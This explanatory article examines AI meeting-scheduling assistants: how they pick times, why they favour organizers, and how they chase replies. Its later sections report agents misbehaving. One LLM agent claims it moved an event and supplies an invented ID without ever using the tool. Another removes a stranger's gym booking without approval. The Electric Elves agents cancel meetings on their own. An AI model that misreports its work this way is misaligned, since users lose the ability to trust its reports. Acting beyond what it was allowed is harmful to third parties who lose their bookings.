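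In the second test, 18 organizers chose meeting times, and outside raters judged their decisions. The raters considered 72% of the decisions made with Togedule good, compared with 61% of those made with written messages and 22% of those made with the calendar. Organizers were significantly faster with Togedule than with the calendar, but neither quality nor speed was significantly better than with written messages.

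Those percentages correspond to 13, 11 and 4 good decisions out of 18, a total of 28, though the paper elsewhere gives 33. A decision only had to score above the average rating to count as "good". Since organizers had both new recommendations and controls for setting people's priority, the test can't show how much the shrinking list contributed. Even so, organizers did much better reading people's messages than looking at a calendar coloured by popularity, presumably because the messages contained preferences that the colours left out.

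A shrinking list could also hide a good time. If Ana and Ben have marked only times they score 5 or more, Tuesday 15:00 is the only one they share. If the program showed Cho only that time, Cho would quickly accept it and would never see Wednesday 11:00 without asking for more options. The group loses one point here, and could lose more if the first two replies were less representative of the group.

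### Searching all the calendars together

A central search avoids these effects of timing because the program handles everyone's constraints at once. But it needs all three people's availability and scores, and a rule for combining them. When people meet in different places, it also needs their travel times, which Shapen, Zivan and Meisels include in their definition of the problem. The MeetMate prototype does a partial search of this kind, for the organizer alone.

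The rule can matter as much as the scores:

| Rule | Chosen time | Scores for Ana, Ben and Cho |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total, moving nothing | Wednesday 11:00 | 2, 9, 7 (total 18) |
| Best result for the worst-off person, moving nothing | Tuesday 15:00 | 5, 6, 6 (lowest 5) |
| Highest product, moving nothing | Tuesday 15:00 | 5 × 6 × 6 = 180 |
| Highest total, allowing moves | Thursday 14:00 | 6, 8, 9 (total 20 after the cost of 3) |

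In *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System*, Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1994) had users spread "convenience points" over possible times and chose the schedule with the highest total. As they acknowledge, a schedule worth 0 to one person and 11 to another then beats one worth 5 to each. Multiplying the scores, an approach that goes back to John Nash, gives a more even result because one very low score sharply reduces the product. For Ana's meeting, choosing Wednesday over Tuesday 15:00 gives Ben three more points and Cho one more but Ana three fewer, so the total rises by one while the product falls from 180 to 126.

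People who know the rule can exploit it. If Ana scores Wednesday at 0 instead of 2, Wednesday's total falls to 16 and the program books Tuesday 15:00, which she prefers. If she can block out every time except Tuesday 9:00, she gets that slot, which she scored 8. But if Ben also blocks out everything except Wednesday 11:00, they have no time in common. Ephrati and colleagues compare this to a game of chicken, in which each person refuses to budge and counts on the others to give way.

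Their remedy was the Clarke tax, which charges each user points equal to the loss that the user's scores impose on everybody else. With honest scores, the program chooses Wednesday. Without Ben's scores, it would have chosen Tuesday 15:00, which is worth 11 to Ana and Cho together, compared with 9 for Wednesday. Ben therefore pays the difference of 2 points. Ana pays nothing, because Wednesday would have won without her.

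If Ana now lies and scores Wednesday at 0, she gets Tuesday 15:00, which is worth 5 points to her. But Ben and Cho's combined score drops from 16 to 12, so she loses 4 points and is left with 1, instead of the 2 she would have had if she had scored honestly.

Ephrati and colleagues offer a proof that users of this system always do best by being honest, but Crawford and Veloso report that the guarantee fails. One likely weakness is that unspent points give a user more influence over later meetings, so the best choice for one meeting may not be the best over a month. The system also has to stop people from hiding free time or trading points, and make them attend meetings. An employer might be able to enforce these rules, but Ana can't impose them on a client.

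### What the scores leave out

Choosing a time is harder in practice than in the table, because assistants almost never have such scores. Doodle let organizers offer a "maybe" option in 2011, but Zou and colleagues found so few polls using it that they left those polls out of their study. Song and colleagues suggest that Togedule could instead learn preferences from people's past choices, but warn that this could expose their habits.

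Even when people give scores, one person's 6 may not mean the same as another's. Suppose Ben feels the same as before but uses only the lower half of the scale, so that his scores for Tuesday 9:00, Tuesday 15:00 and Wednesday 11:00 are 1, 3 and 4.5. The totals become 11, 14 and 13.5, so Ben's favourite time, Wednesday, now loses to Tuesday 15:00. Multiplying the scores avoids this problem, because halving all of Ben's scores halves every product and leaves the order the same. But multiplying doesn't help if people disagree about what counts as zero.

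Ephrati and colleagues make users' preferences comparable by giving everyone the same allowance of points and assuming that a point means roughly the same to each person. This is a reasonable convention for coworkers, but a parent who can meet only during school hours may need more points than someone without that limit.

A time's score may also depend on who will attend. In one of their examples, a user is happy to meet in the evening but has nightmares after seeing one colleague then. A scheduler would choose midday for a meeting with that colleague only if its scores took into account who was attending. Otherwise it would choose the evening.

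The list of people isn't always fixed, either. Monday 10:00 would be an excellent time if Ana and Cho could meet without Ben. In *Learning in automated negotiation*, Renting (2025) defines the task as finding a time for all the intended participants "or an acceptable subset thereof", and points out that this leaves open who decides what is acceptable. The problem is easiest if the organizer decides and hardest if the group does. People may also disagree about what is acceptable, for example if Ana thinks a colleague could stand in for Ben and Ben thinks nobody could. In practice, organizers also change the meeting itself. In Renting's example, an organizer who can't find an early enough time shortens the meeting, which makes two earlier slots possible.

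Moving Ana's appointment raises a different difficulty, because someone has to bear the 3-point loss. If Ana bears it, her score for Thursday drops to 3, and a rule that protects the worst-off person still selects Tuesday 15:00. If the person she was due to meet on Thursday bears it, the three participants' scores remain 6, 8 and 9. Thursday then appears fairest, and a program that considers only the participants will choose it even under the worst-off rule, because the table leaves out the fourth person.

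For large meetings, such moves may be unavoidable. Crawford and Veloso simulated 20 scheduling programs that freely shared their users' open times. The number of messages needed to schedule 20 more meetings rose sharply once the calendars started with about 120. Most of the messages were about the one meeting that all 20 users had to attend, which could fit only if smaller meetings moved.

A booking can affect people outside the meeting even if it doesn't move any existing meeting. In an example from Ephrati and colleagues, two people take the better of two free slots, which is worth 11 points to them. A third person then asks to meet them both. That meeting would have been worth 44 points in the slot they took, but is worth nothing in the remaining one. A program that collected several requests before booking any could have avoided the loss, but the first two people would have had to wait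 for an answer.

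## Why the organizer's preferences usually prevailed

Ana got the time she wanted because her assistant knew her wishes in detail but got only a yes or no from her guests. Companies designed real assistants in much the same way, and their workflows are well documented. It is harder to tell how often invitees ended up with a worse time than they would have negotiated for themselves.

No published study appears to have asked the organizers and invitees of the same meetings how satisfied they were with a one-sided assistant. Cranshaw and colleagues interviewed and emailed Calendar.help's users, who were organizers. In the largest trial, these users arranged meetings with 1,981 different invitees, about eleven per user. The researchers heard invitees' opinions second-hand, as when a recruiter passed on a job candidate's complaint that Cal was pushy. Song and colleagues tested attendees and organizers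 separately, but Togedule is a polling tool, and they measured the attendees' mental load and the quality of the organizers' decisions, two measures that can't be compared directly.

Vendors tended to talk about speed. In Quartz's *‘You’re a real sweetheart’*, x.ai's founder, Dennis Mortensen, said people took an average of 2.2 days to set up a meeting and his assistants took 1.8. x.ai also asked for star ratings, but in an exchange reproduced in Serious Insights' *Time to Take on Time as X.AI Repositions and Extends Scheduling Agent*, it sent the request to the organizer. The claim that organizers usually got their way is therefore an inference from how the products worked.

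### One calendar and one set of preferences

An assistant began with information from the organizer only. *x.ai's Personal Assistant AI Robot Schedules Meetings For You* (Wyers, 2014) described Amy as writing its proposals from the customer's calendar. In *Adventures with my AI personal assistant*, Paul Miller reported that when he signed up, x.ai also asked how long his usual meetings should last and where he liked to hold them. In the exchange that Serious Insights reproduces, Amy sets aside 15 minutes of "breather time" for the organizer but mentions none for the invitee, Emma.

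Stored preferences matter most when a request is vague. According to Meghan Miller's *Best Practices*, a help page for customers, Clara fills gaps from the user's saved preferences and offers the user's next available times if the request gives no time frame. Since people leave out so many details, the organizer's defaults can settle much of a meeting before anyone else has heard about it. Organizers didn't necessarily want this. In the study by Lawless and colleagues, they wanted to consult the people they were inviting.

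A single invitee still makes the final pick when the ballot is drawn from the organizer's free times. If Bob, the organizer, has a fairly open week and no strong preferences, Alice, the invitee, can pick her favourite of several times, and the result may suit her better than him. His advantage grows when he has few free times or when his stored preferences remove some of them. With a larger group, the assistant could also make the final pick, as it did for Ana. Most Calendar.help meetings had one invitee, so the organizer's advantage usually came, probably, from which times were on the ballot.

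An invitee could always suggest a time that wasn't on the list, but the routine process wasn't designed for this. The most common reason a Calendar.help request reached an expert, accounting for 32% of such requests, was that an invitee had sent several replies or one that the workflow didn't expect. The experts could read the suggestion and act on it. A service without staff presumably had more reason to steer people back to the list.

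### Who did the work and who paid

Cranshaw and colleagues acknowledge that Cal saved organizers considerable time but might frustrate some invitees, who still had to compare the offered times with their own calendars and write back. This work may also have affected which time was chosen, because someone who has found one workable slot has little reason to check the others or explain why a different one would be better.

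x.ai wanted its emails to get prompt answers. When MIT Technology Review's reporter asked Amy to pass on the reminder about the laptop, the reply explained that it sent only scheduling messages so that guests would "feel the urgency and importance" of its emails.

The organizer, or the organizer's employer, was also the customer. Mortensen said in 33voices' *x.ai’s Quest to Schedule 10 Billion Meetings* that x.ai wanted a price people would think worth paying and companies could fairly reimburse. Invitees paid nothing, so a vendor had little to gain from favoring them over a subscriber.

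The subscriber also had the controls. Amy's emails to the organizer included links to stop scheduling, move the meeting or cancel it. If some guests couldn't attend, the organizer could make one of them optional and continue scheduling. Clara's users can also tell it which people are optional.

Vendors had a commercial reason to treat invitees well, because invitees might become customers. Mortensen expected a guest who dealt with Amy to wonder why the organizer had an assistant and they didn't. He also told the NZ Herald that if the assistants alienated people, x.ai could fail along with its 47 rivals. Clara Labs promises that the people its customers meet will get the service they would expect from a skilled human assistant. These incentives encourage courtesy and competence, but they don't require the assistant to give invitees better meeting times. An invitee might even sign up after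 seeing how well the assistant serves the organizer.

### Refusal

An invitee's main power was the ability to say no. According to CBS News' *Let an AI personal assistant schedule your day*, Amy had to find a time that worked and a place everyone agreed to, and one stubborn person could prevent that. Paul Miller first tried x.ai's Andrew on a colleague, a former executive assistant, who deliberately kept changing her mind and suggesting venues she knew wouldn't work. Andrew handed the task back to Miller. An invitee with real difficulties could presumably have had the same effect.

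Refusing a time is a crude way to express a preference, because it doesn't show whether the person has a flight or just mildly dislikes mornings. Still, one attendee in Song and colleagues' preliminary study left out times that might have worked to emphasize the ones that suited them best. If Ben had done the same with Ana's ballot and accepted only Tuesday at 15:00, her assistant would have had to book that time.

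A refusal carries more weight when the organizer needs the meeting more than the invitee does. A recruiter pursuing a sought-after engineer will find another time, while an applicant with no other offers will probably accept any time offered. In a group, the organizer can also weaken a refusal by making that person optional, so only people the organizer can't do without have a real veto.

### Grudin's argument about work and benefit

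Office software had a similar imbalance long before Amy. Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) is the field that studies software for groups. In *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, Jonathan Grudin (1988) argued that such software often fails because some people have to do extra work while others get the benefit.

His opening case was automatic meeting scheduling, then a common feature of office calendar systems. The person calling a meeting listed the participants, and the program checked their calendars, found a time when all were free and notified them. This worked only if everyone kept an electronic calendar and usually let the program fill their free time.

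Susan Ehrlich's research suggested that managers and executives had up-to-date electronic calendars, largely because their secretaries maintained them, but that few of their subordinates kept one. If a manager called a meeting with subordinates, a scheduling program would treat their blank calendars as open at every hour and book a time that clashed with something else. Scheduling meetings among managers wasn't much easier, because their free time was "never really free", as Ehrlich put it, so it was wise to ask their secretaries anyway.

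The feature was thus supposed to save time for the manager who called the meeting, but subordinates would have had to maintain calendars they had no other use for. An employer could have ordered them to do it, though Grudin thought the benefit too small to justify that. He also pointed out that collective benefit is hard to define. If a program takes an hour a week from every member of a group and saves one person an hour, is it worth having? What if that person is the group's manager, or a vice president?

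Companies built these features anyway because, Grudin argued, the managers who approved them could easily picture the benefit to people like themselves and overlooked the work for everyone else. They learned little from failures, because a short laboratory test can't reproduce office politics, and field studies are slow and hard to interpret. He thought the best remedy was to give every user a direct benefit, by reducing the extra work, rewarding people for it or adding features they wanted. For calendars, he suggested adding a way to book rooms and equipment.

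Later evidence supports the diagnosis and mostly supports the remedy. *Discretionary Adoption of Group Support Software* (Palen and Grudin, 2017) describes a scheduler from 1990 that sounds a lot like Amy. It consulted the calendars of people who kept them and contacted everyone else directly. It worked technically, but its designer reported that it went unused because it required work from people who saw no benefit.

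Shared calendars had become common at Microsoft and Sun Microsystems by 1994 and 1995, when Palen interviewed 17 employees of the two companies. From follow-up surveys, Palen and Grudin conservatively estimate that at least 75% of employees at each company used the shared calendar, without any order from senior management. Many had adopted it for their own reasons. At Microsoft, 93% of developers considered automatic reminders important, compared with 60% of administrative assistants. Half of Sun's respondents and 59% of Microsoft's also felt at least some peer pressure.

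*When Are Group Scheduling Tools Useful?* (Mosier and Tammaro, 1997) reports a similar result from a trial of the scheduling program Meeting Maker in a scattered department of the MITRE Corporation. Afterward, 90% of participants wanted to keep the program, though problems arose when some people didn't use it or couldn't get access.

Email assistants avoid the main obstacle that Grudin identified. Alice doesn't need new software or an electronic calendar; she only has to answer an email. Grudin's argument also concerns *additional* work, and Alice would have had to check her week and reply even if Bob had written to her himself. Cal takes over Bob's share of the work and leaves hers roughly unchanged. This is unequal, but it gives her little reason to resist, so the product can be useful to Bob even if nobody else adopts it.

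The argument also does not explain why x.ai and Microsoft's Scheduler closed, since there is no sign that invitees revolted in either case. Grudin's analysis is better at explaining why these assistants favoured the organizer. Palen and Grudin write that a scheduler has "no chance" unless it appeals to the manager or administrator who calls meetings. Grudin adds in *Groupware and Social Dynamics* that reducing other people's work is hard in practice because designers naturally concentrate on the main beneficiary.

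### Seniors and peers

Grudin thought that people might accept an unequal burden when the person who benefits has higher status. The dictaphone was his example, since it saves an executive time and gives a secretary more to do. Calendar.help's users also seem to have considered status when deciding whom they could burden. According to Cranshaw and colleagues, they typically avoided using Cal to arrange meetings with people senior to them in their organization.

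Having an assistant could also cause problems between equals. One user, whose job was to build relationships with his counterparts at other companies, worried that it would seem to place him above them, so he sometimes called Cal his colleague. Others enjoyed the added status, including a woman whose contacts wanted to know how to get their own electronic assistant.

Paul Miller also arranged his most important meetings himself, and he found the barriers to letting Andrew schedule everything more social than technological. Brookings' *Should I worry about Amy the AI robot taking my job* speculates that an invitee could take offence at being handed to a machine and answer slowly or not at all, a risk that might have worried organizers like Miller even without proof.

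These accounts are evidence against the idea that organizers used assistants to impose on everyone. But if organizers kept Cal away from their superiors, the meetings it arranged were disproportionately with juniors, equals and outsiders. In some of those, the organizer would have got the better time without any software, because they were the more important person. Cranshaw and colleagues do not report how many meetings users kept from Cal, so nobody can say how much of the organizer's advantage came from rank.

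### Should the assistant have been neutral?

One defence of these products is that an assistant should favour the person it works for. Bob gave Cal access to his calendar so that it would protect his time. A human assistant who gave away the boss's only free morning because a stranger preferred it would soon lose the job. Alice can speak for herself, and she knows her own week better than Cal could guess it. She may also find it easier to deal with an assistant that openly favours Bob than with a supposedly neutral one, because she knows when to push back. Newer assistants built on language models sometimes yield to whoever is making the request, so Bob can't count on them to favour him.

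Alice has no say in whether to use Cal. Bob copies it in, and if she doesn't want to deal with it, she has to either ask him to arrange the meeting himself, which may seem fussy, or give up the meeting. The same is true when Bob has a human assistant, but then Alice at least knows what she is dealing with. Invitees often didn't know they were dealing with software. RedMonk's *At Long Last, Some Scheduling Help* reports that most people never realized Amy was software, and leaves open whether etiquette required telling them. MIT Technology Review's reporter needed a couple of emails to work it out. Clara Labs writes that many recipients don't realize they are working with AI and that this is "not an accident". Some organizers were more open, and introduced Cal as a bot or a virtual assistant.

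Hiding that the assistant was software was a fault, but the loyalty defence still holds. Alice could tell that Cal worked for Bob because its emails referred to his calendar. The defence is weaker when the invitee can't realistically refuse, because it depends on both sides being able to protect their own interests.

Loyalty to Bob also justifies less than the products did. It may require Cal to keep Bob's mornings free, but not to assume that Alice likes every time she can manage. If Bob is equally happy with two times, asking Alice which one she prefers hardly inconveniences him. A considerate human assistant would ask, if only because Bob has to get on with Alice afterwards.

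### Attempts to include the invitees

One way to give invitees more weight was to make them customers as well. In MediaPost's *The Magic of AI and Amy Ingram*, the writer used Amy and Mortensen used Andrew, and they had a time for their call within seconds. By early 2019, Serious Insights reported, x.ai confirmed meetings instantly when everyone used it. With access to each person's calendar and settings, the service could respect everybody's hard constraints from the start, without asking anyone to vote on times. x.ai doesn't seem to have explained publicly how it chose when two customers' preferences conflicted, so it might still have picked a time that both could make but only the organizer liked.

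Few meetings qualified in any case. Paul Miller first encountered Amy as an invitee and waited about nine months for his own account, during which he met nobody else who used x.ai. Grudin's later article describes this as a problem of critical mass. Even if everyone would gain once enough people had joined, the first users may leave before then. x.ai's customers, though, could use the ordinary email service in the meantime.

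Colleagues had a better chance than strangers of having their preferences considered. An early user at RedMonk could not give Amy access to coworkers' calendars and found no group features. x.ai learned that, at the old team price of $59, organizations treated the assistant as a luxury and gave it to people as a reward. The relaunch at the end of 2018 cut the price to $12 per user, which the company said brought in more team members. The service could also book conference rooms, as Grudin had recommended thirty years earlier. If everyone on a team subscribed, they could schedule meetings with each other instantly, but the team's clients and job applicants still received a ballot or a booking link.

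Other changes in the relaunch gave organizers more control. Amy now asked them, but not the guests, whether it was more important to hold the meeting or to have everyone there.

Access to an invitee's calendar is of limited help, as Palen and Grudin's study of Microsoft and Sun shows. At Microsoft, the default setting let colleagues see only when someone was free or busy. Employees typically picked an open slot and sent an invitation without asking first, which struck outsiders as blunt. Sun's default let colleagues read the entries themselves, so they could see that a meeting across town needed half an hour's travel, or guess which appointment would be easier to move. Four-fifths of users at each company kept the default. Like Microsoft's employees, an assistant that can see only free and busy times can avoid a clash but can't tell that an open hour follows a long drive.

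Asking people to state their priorities openly also causes problems. Palen and Grudin describe another system, from 1990, that let users publicly rank their meetings by priority. It performed well in controlled experiments, but people in real offices were reluctant to use the rankings because anyone whose meeting ranked less than high might take offence.

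## Chasing replies and moving booked meetings

After the assistant sends out a ballot, some people take days to reply and some never do. Someone who has accepted a time may also need to change it later. The assistant has to decide how often to send reminders, whether to go ahead without someone, when to consult the organizer and when to give up. Each choice takes up somebody's time, often somebody other than the organizer.

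### How often to remind people

Organizers valued Calendar.help's persistent follow-up. Some told Cranshaw and colleagues that chasing unresponsive people was the worst part of scheduling. In the 2016 trial, Cal automatically reminded anyone who hadn't answered the ballot. If they still didn't reply, the request went to an expert worker, who could write a personal message.

Missing replies contributed to 26% of the cases that reached an expert, unexpected replies to 32%, and the lack of a time that suited everyone to 27%. The automatic reminder brought in an estimated 15–22% more replies. The team then built a second reminder, which it expected to add another 5–7%. Even with the experts' help, 14% of all requests never got a reply.

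These figures suggest that the experts' messages achieved little. Since 61% of requests reached an expert, the silent cases made up about 16% of all requests. If 14% stayed silent to the end, the experts got replies in only about 2%. The estimate is rough because the two percentages may not count the same cases, but it supports the team's next step, a rule that would automatically cancel a request if nobody had replied after the second reminder. Cal would warn the organizer first, and the organizer could keep the request open. The team hadn't yet deployed the rule when it published the paper, so there are no figures on how often organizers stepped in.

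The rule treats silence as a refusal. That was probably often right in this trial, because many users were recruiters, and ignoring a recruiter's email is an easy way to decline. It would work less well with a busy client who plans to reply a few days later.

Reminders can also annoy people. The recruiter whose job candidate found Cal pushy didn't want to put the candidate off, and joked about having reported the complaint to Cal's manager. The team responded to such concerns by sending follow-ups only during business hours. The team designed the cancellation rule to save workers' time, but it would also have limited how long Cal could pester anyone.

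Clara Labs promises more persistence. In *The Scheduling Scenarios That Trip Up Most AI Tools*, the company says an assistant should keep checking in until the meeting is confirmed or there is a clear signal that it isn't happening. Taken literally, this means the assistant never stops sending reminders just because people don't reply. An organizer may want that, but every extra reminder goes to people who have already ignored the earlier ones, and Calendar.help's estimates suggest that few of them will answer.

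### The Electric Elves

An assistant that is unsure what to do can ask its principal, but the principal may not answer either. Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem more than ten years before Amy existed. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) looks back on their project, in which almost a dozen software agents, each representing one person, worked continuously for seven months in a real office. Its lessons concern privacy, office social norms and how much an agent should decide alone.

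The agents, all called Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, could move a meeting when their user was running late, order lunch and volunteer the user to give a talk. They tracked people's locations by GPS and warned colleagues about delays. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* describes a day when traffic delayed the team's leader, Milind Tambe, on a trip to the airport, and his agent, without his help, dealt with the meeting he was about to miss.

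*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) explains what went wrong. The first agents learned from their users' choices. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked what the user wanted, and asked whether it should handle such cases alone in future. It used the answers to learn one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask.

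When the rules required Friday to ask the user, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team therefore gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday acted alone. This helped, but the agents still made some dramatic mistakes. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralized from a few examples. It also volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Another agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

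### Acting alone or waiting for a person

In the redesigned system, Friday planned a sequence of steps. It might ask the user, wait for a while, postpone the meeting to gain time, and finally decide alone. To compare plans, it used estimates of how good the user's decision and its own would be, how likely the user was to reply by a given time, what the delay would cost the team, and what it would cost to postpone the meeting. If the quality of each decision doesn't change over time, the value of asking the user and then acting alone at time *T* is:

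(chance of a reply before *T*) × (quality of the user's decision − average cost of waiting for it) + (chance of no reply) × (quality of the agent's decision − cost of waiting until *T*)

Friday should take the decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of having the user decide. That point comes quickly when a room full of people is waiting. But if the harm grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays the same, waiting is as worthwhile after an hour as at the start, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting.

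Postponing the meeting is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate. The extra time is wasted if the user is unlikely to answer, and unnecessary if a reply is about to arrive. The model can also give each further postponement a larger penalty, because people get more annoyed each time. Friday would then favor one long delay over 50 short ones.

The researchers estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when asked whether they would give a talk. A five-minute limit therefore made sense only for people at their desks. When Scerri and colleagues compared plans using these estimates, no plan did well in every situation. Waiting forever always did badly, and most of the good plans ended with Friday deciding.

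The new agents made many thousands of choices about when to act alone. Scerri and colleagues, who designed the agents, report that these choices were consistently sensible. They also found that users sometimes wanted firmer control, so they let users forbid or require particular actions. A user could presumably have stopped Friday from ever cancelling a meeting with the director.

These agents worked among colleagues, and the redesign took into account the burden on the whole team. An assistant that serves only the organizer has no such reason to consider an invitee's wasted time, unless the organizer cares about it.

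### Five invitees, one of them silent

Clara Labs describes a case in which four of the five people invited to a meeting reply within a day and the fifth doesn't answer for a week. It says most tools either wait indefinitely or book the meeting without confirming that the fifth person is free.

If Ana's assistant waits for Fay's reply, the people who answered promptly have to keep Friday morning free, while Fay loses nothing. If the assistant books the meeting anyway, Fay may have a clash. If the meeting would be pointless without her, the other five also risk wasting an hour.

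The choice can depend on whose time the assistant counts, as in this invented example. Fay is essential, and there is a 40% chance that she can't make Friday and a 20% chance that she will answer within a day. Each of the four people who accepted loses the equivalent of 10 minutes by keeping the slot free for another day. Ana has a quiet week, so she loses nothing by waiting. If Fay answers in time, nobody wastes an hour. The table gives the expected loss in minutes.

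| Choice | Ana | The four who accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book now | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Wait a day, then book | 19 | 117 | 136 |
| Ask Ana, who phones Fay at once | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If the assistant can't reach Ana and counts only her time, it will wait, because another day's delay takes none of her time and may spare her a wasted hour. If it counts everyone's time, it will book now. Waiting would be better for the group only if the chance of a reply within the day were above one in three.

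Asking Ana causes by far the least trouble, provided she answers. If she is on a plane, the other four are still waiting and the assistant has the same problem as Friday. It therefore needs a deadline for her answer and a fallback if none comes. Calendar.help's automatic cancellation suits a meeting with one silent invitee, but here it would discard four people's replies. The assistant could instead book Friday provisionally and tell Fay that the time can still change.

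Ana could also have said in advance whether it mattered that everyone attended, as x.ai's customers could after its relaunch. If Fay is optional, the others lose little by going ahead without her, but Fay risks missing a meeting she may care about.

Clara Labs recommends following up with the person who hasn't replied, then letting the organizer decide. Ana, as organizer, is usually the best judge of whether the meeting can go ahead without Fay. But she may also lose the least from a delay, so the assistant should at least tell her that four people are holding the time.

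### Losing track of a booked meeting

To move a meeting people have already accepted, an assistant has to know what has happened so far. Clara Labs gives the example of an email sent at 7am asking to move a call three hours away. The assistant has to recognize that the message is about a confirmed meeting, find another time, cancel the old invitation and send a new one. Calendar.help left rescheduling to its experts. One user, who had thought Cal could only set up meetings, called the result "magical".

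The Next Web's *I got into a creepy fight with an AI assistant* (2018) describes a writer arranging a call with an editor, who copied in Amy. Amy first emailed the writer on a Saturday and had sent three follow-ups by Monday morning. After the call, the writer emailed the editor more details, and Amy replied offering new times to reschedule the meeting. The writer explained that they had already had the meeting, but Amy sent the same offer again a few minutes later. The exchange continued until the writer was typing every other word in capitals.

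Amy's software had probably mistaken the follow-up email for a request to move the call. It had also lost track of the meeting's state, meaning whether it was still waiting for replies, booked, cancelled or over. A meeting that is over can't be rescheduled, and if the call was in the editor's calendar, the software could have checked its date without understanding the email.

The writer could only try to correct the mistake by sending another email, which the same software would misread, whereas organizers had links to stop or cancel Amy's work. In Calendar.help, an email saying that the meeting had already happened would probably have counted as an unexpected reply and gone to an expert. Amy could at least have stopped and alerted the editor after the first correction failed.

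### Errors by language-model agents

A current language model would almost certainly understand the writer's correction, but agents built on these models can still be wrong about what they have done. *An Agentic Tale* (Lhotka, March 2026) gives an example, told in the agent's voice. The user wanted an event moved to 4pm Central Time. The agent reported that it had made the change and supplied an event ID, but it had invented the ID and never used the calendar tool.

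When the user complained, the agent did use the tool, but a bug made the tool ignore the time zone and put the event at 11am. The agent trusted the tool's success message and kept trying until the user counted four wrong entries. The agent could have caught the error after the first attempt by looking at the calendar.

*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) records a similar mistake in a simulated calendar. An agent that was supposed to reschedule an event created a new one and left the old one in place. It then wrote itself a rule to check the calendar after every such change. In *ASPERA* (2025), two OpenAI models, both now old, misread the request. GPT-4o had to cancel the next week's Wednesday meetings but cancelled the current week's. o1 had to move one day's meetings to the following Monday but moved every meeting up to that Monday.

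Following up also requires an agent to keep track of time. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls reasoning about time a known weakness of leading models, for example when booking a cab after a three-minute delay. Ordinary software can do much of this work. Calendar.help's program saved each request while waiting for a reply, sometimes for days, and resumed work on it when the reply arrived.

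Agents without a reliable record can forget what they are waiting for. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, the journalist Evan Ratliff says his agents sometimes forgot what they had asked a human intern to do, so they couldn't check whether she had done it. They also had trouble ending a discussion. R&D World reports that when Ratliff joked about a company offsite, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, until he shut them down.

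Some of the 800 simulated tasks in Gaia2, introduced in *ARE* (2025), require an agent to act at a set time or respond to events that happen while it works. In one Gaia2 task used in *SCLATE* (2026), the agent puts four items in a shopping cart, schedules a party and asks a friend to confirm. The friend replies asking for a Saturday and for cheaper items. The agent then has to move the party, remove the items that cost too much, check out, and ignore a second email that repeats the request. Only 3 of 15 combinations of model and supporting software passed. The task required 14 correct actions, including the shopping, so the result doesn't show how often agents would fail if they only had to move a meeting.

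Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an Australian man asked his AI agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed somebody else from the list. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-security agency, the user hadn't explicitly approved this and the agent couldn't undo it. ASD (2026) recommends that a person review and approve what agents do, particularly when their actions may affect other users.

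## Dealing with the other person's human assistant

When an organizer wants to meet a senior executive, the executive's human assistant often answers the scheduling email. The assistant favors the executive as much as the organizer's software favors the organizer, so the organizer's preferences are less likely to prevail.

Scheduling software probably dealt with human assistants in only a small share of its meetings. In Fargo Inc, Charles Lee, the cofounder of a similar product called Gene, said its target user would not be "the C-level executive who already has an assistant". When the software reached a human assistant, the organizer was therefore probably the junior party and wanted the meeting more. Some organizers avoided this situation, since Calendar.help's users tended not to use Cal with people senior to them.

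### What a human assistant knows

In *Assistance* (2008), Erickson, Danis and colleagues studied administrative assistants, the people they worked for, and their managers. Designers had long treated assistance as a model for how software might help people, but the researchers found that the work of real secretaries had received almost no attention. They set out a model of that work and the skills it requires. Cranshaw and colleagues report that all but one of the assistants said most of their work was related to scheduling.

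*Intelligent Assistants* (Dhiman, Wächter and colleagues, 2022), a review that draws on the 2008 study, lists some of what these assistants do. They skim their principal's email, block out time for events, keep track of what is going on and pull information together for the principal. Good ones observe closely and learn what the principal prefers. The calendar is partly a product of this work, but it records the assistant's decisions without the reasons.

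Human assistants also do a lot without being asked. Dhiman and colleagues took 40 activities from seven studies of assistants, many of them in medicine and teaching. Assistants started about half of these activities on their own initiative, while principals delegated or asked for 35%. (The review calls these shares of articles, but seven articles can't produce such percentages, so they are presumably shares of the 40 activities.)

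Assistants decide whether to let someone interrupt their boss. In *Administrative Assistants as Interruption Mediators*, Dabbish and Baker (2003) interviewed assistants who had won public recognition for their ability and turned their answers into if-then rules for designers of automated systems. A program could follow rules like these only if it knew who was asking, what the boss was doing and how long the matter could wait.

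Scheduling can also depend on rank. A sociologist writing in Inside Higher Ed describes a campus where administrators keep calendars that anyone can check for free time, which in theory makes it unnecessary for an assistant to manage anybody's schedule. The most senior people still have gatekeepers, without whom they could spend all their time planning or attending meetings. This is one person's opinion, but it agrees with Ehrlich's much earlier warning that managers' free time was never really free.

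In this invented example, Alice has a human assistant, Ruth, and Bob wants an hour with Alice next week.

| Time | Alice's calendar | What Ruth knows |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00 | Busy: staff meeting | Alice runs it and can easily start later |
| Tuesday 15:00 | Busy: client call | The client has already moved twice as a favour to Alice |
| Wednesday 9:00 | Free | Alice lands at 6:00 after a night flight and won't want to see anyone |
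| Thursday 14:00 | Busy: "hold" | Alice's own boss asked for this hour but may not need it |

A program that could see the calendar would offer Bob Wednesday at 9:00, the only time that looks free, but Ruth would offer him Tuesday at 10:00 if she thought his business was worth delaying a staff meeting. Because a program and a person can choose different times in this way, Song and colleagues think people still have to confirm a meeting time themselves.

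Ruth also has to fit together everything on the week's calendar. Rose Porges, who manages a Duke University vice president's calendar, calls this a jigsaw puzzle in Duke Today's *Tips from Schedule-Building Pros* (2019). Bob's assistant is asking for one meeting and can't see the rest of the week.

### Amy and the assistant at Brookings

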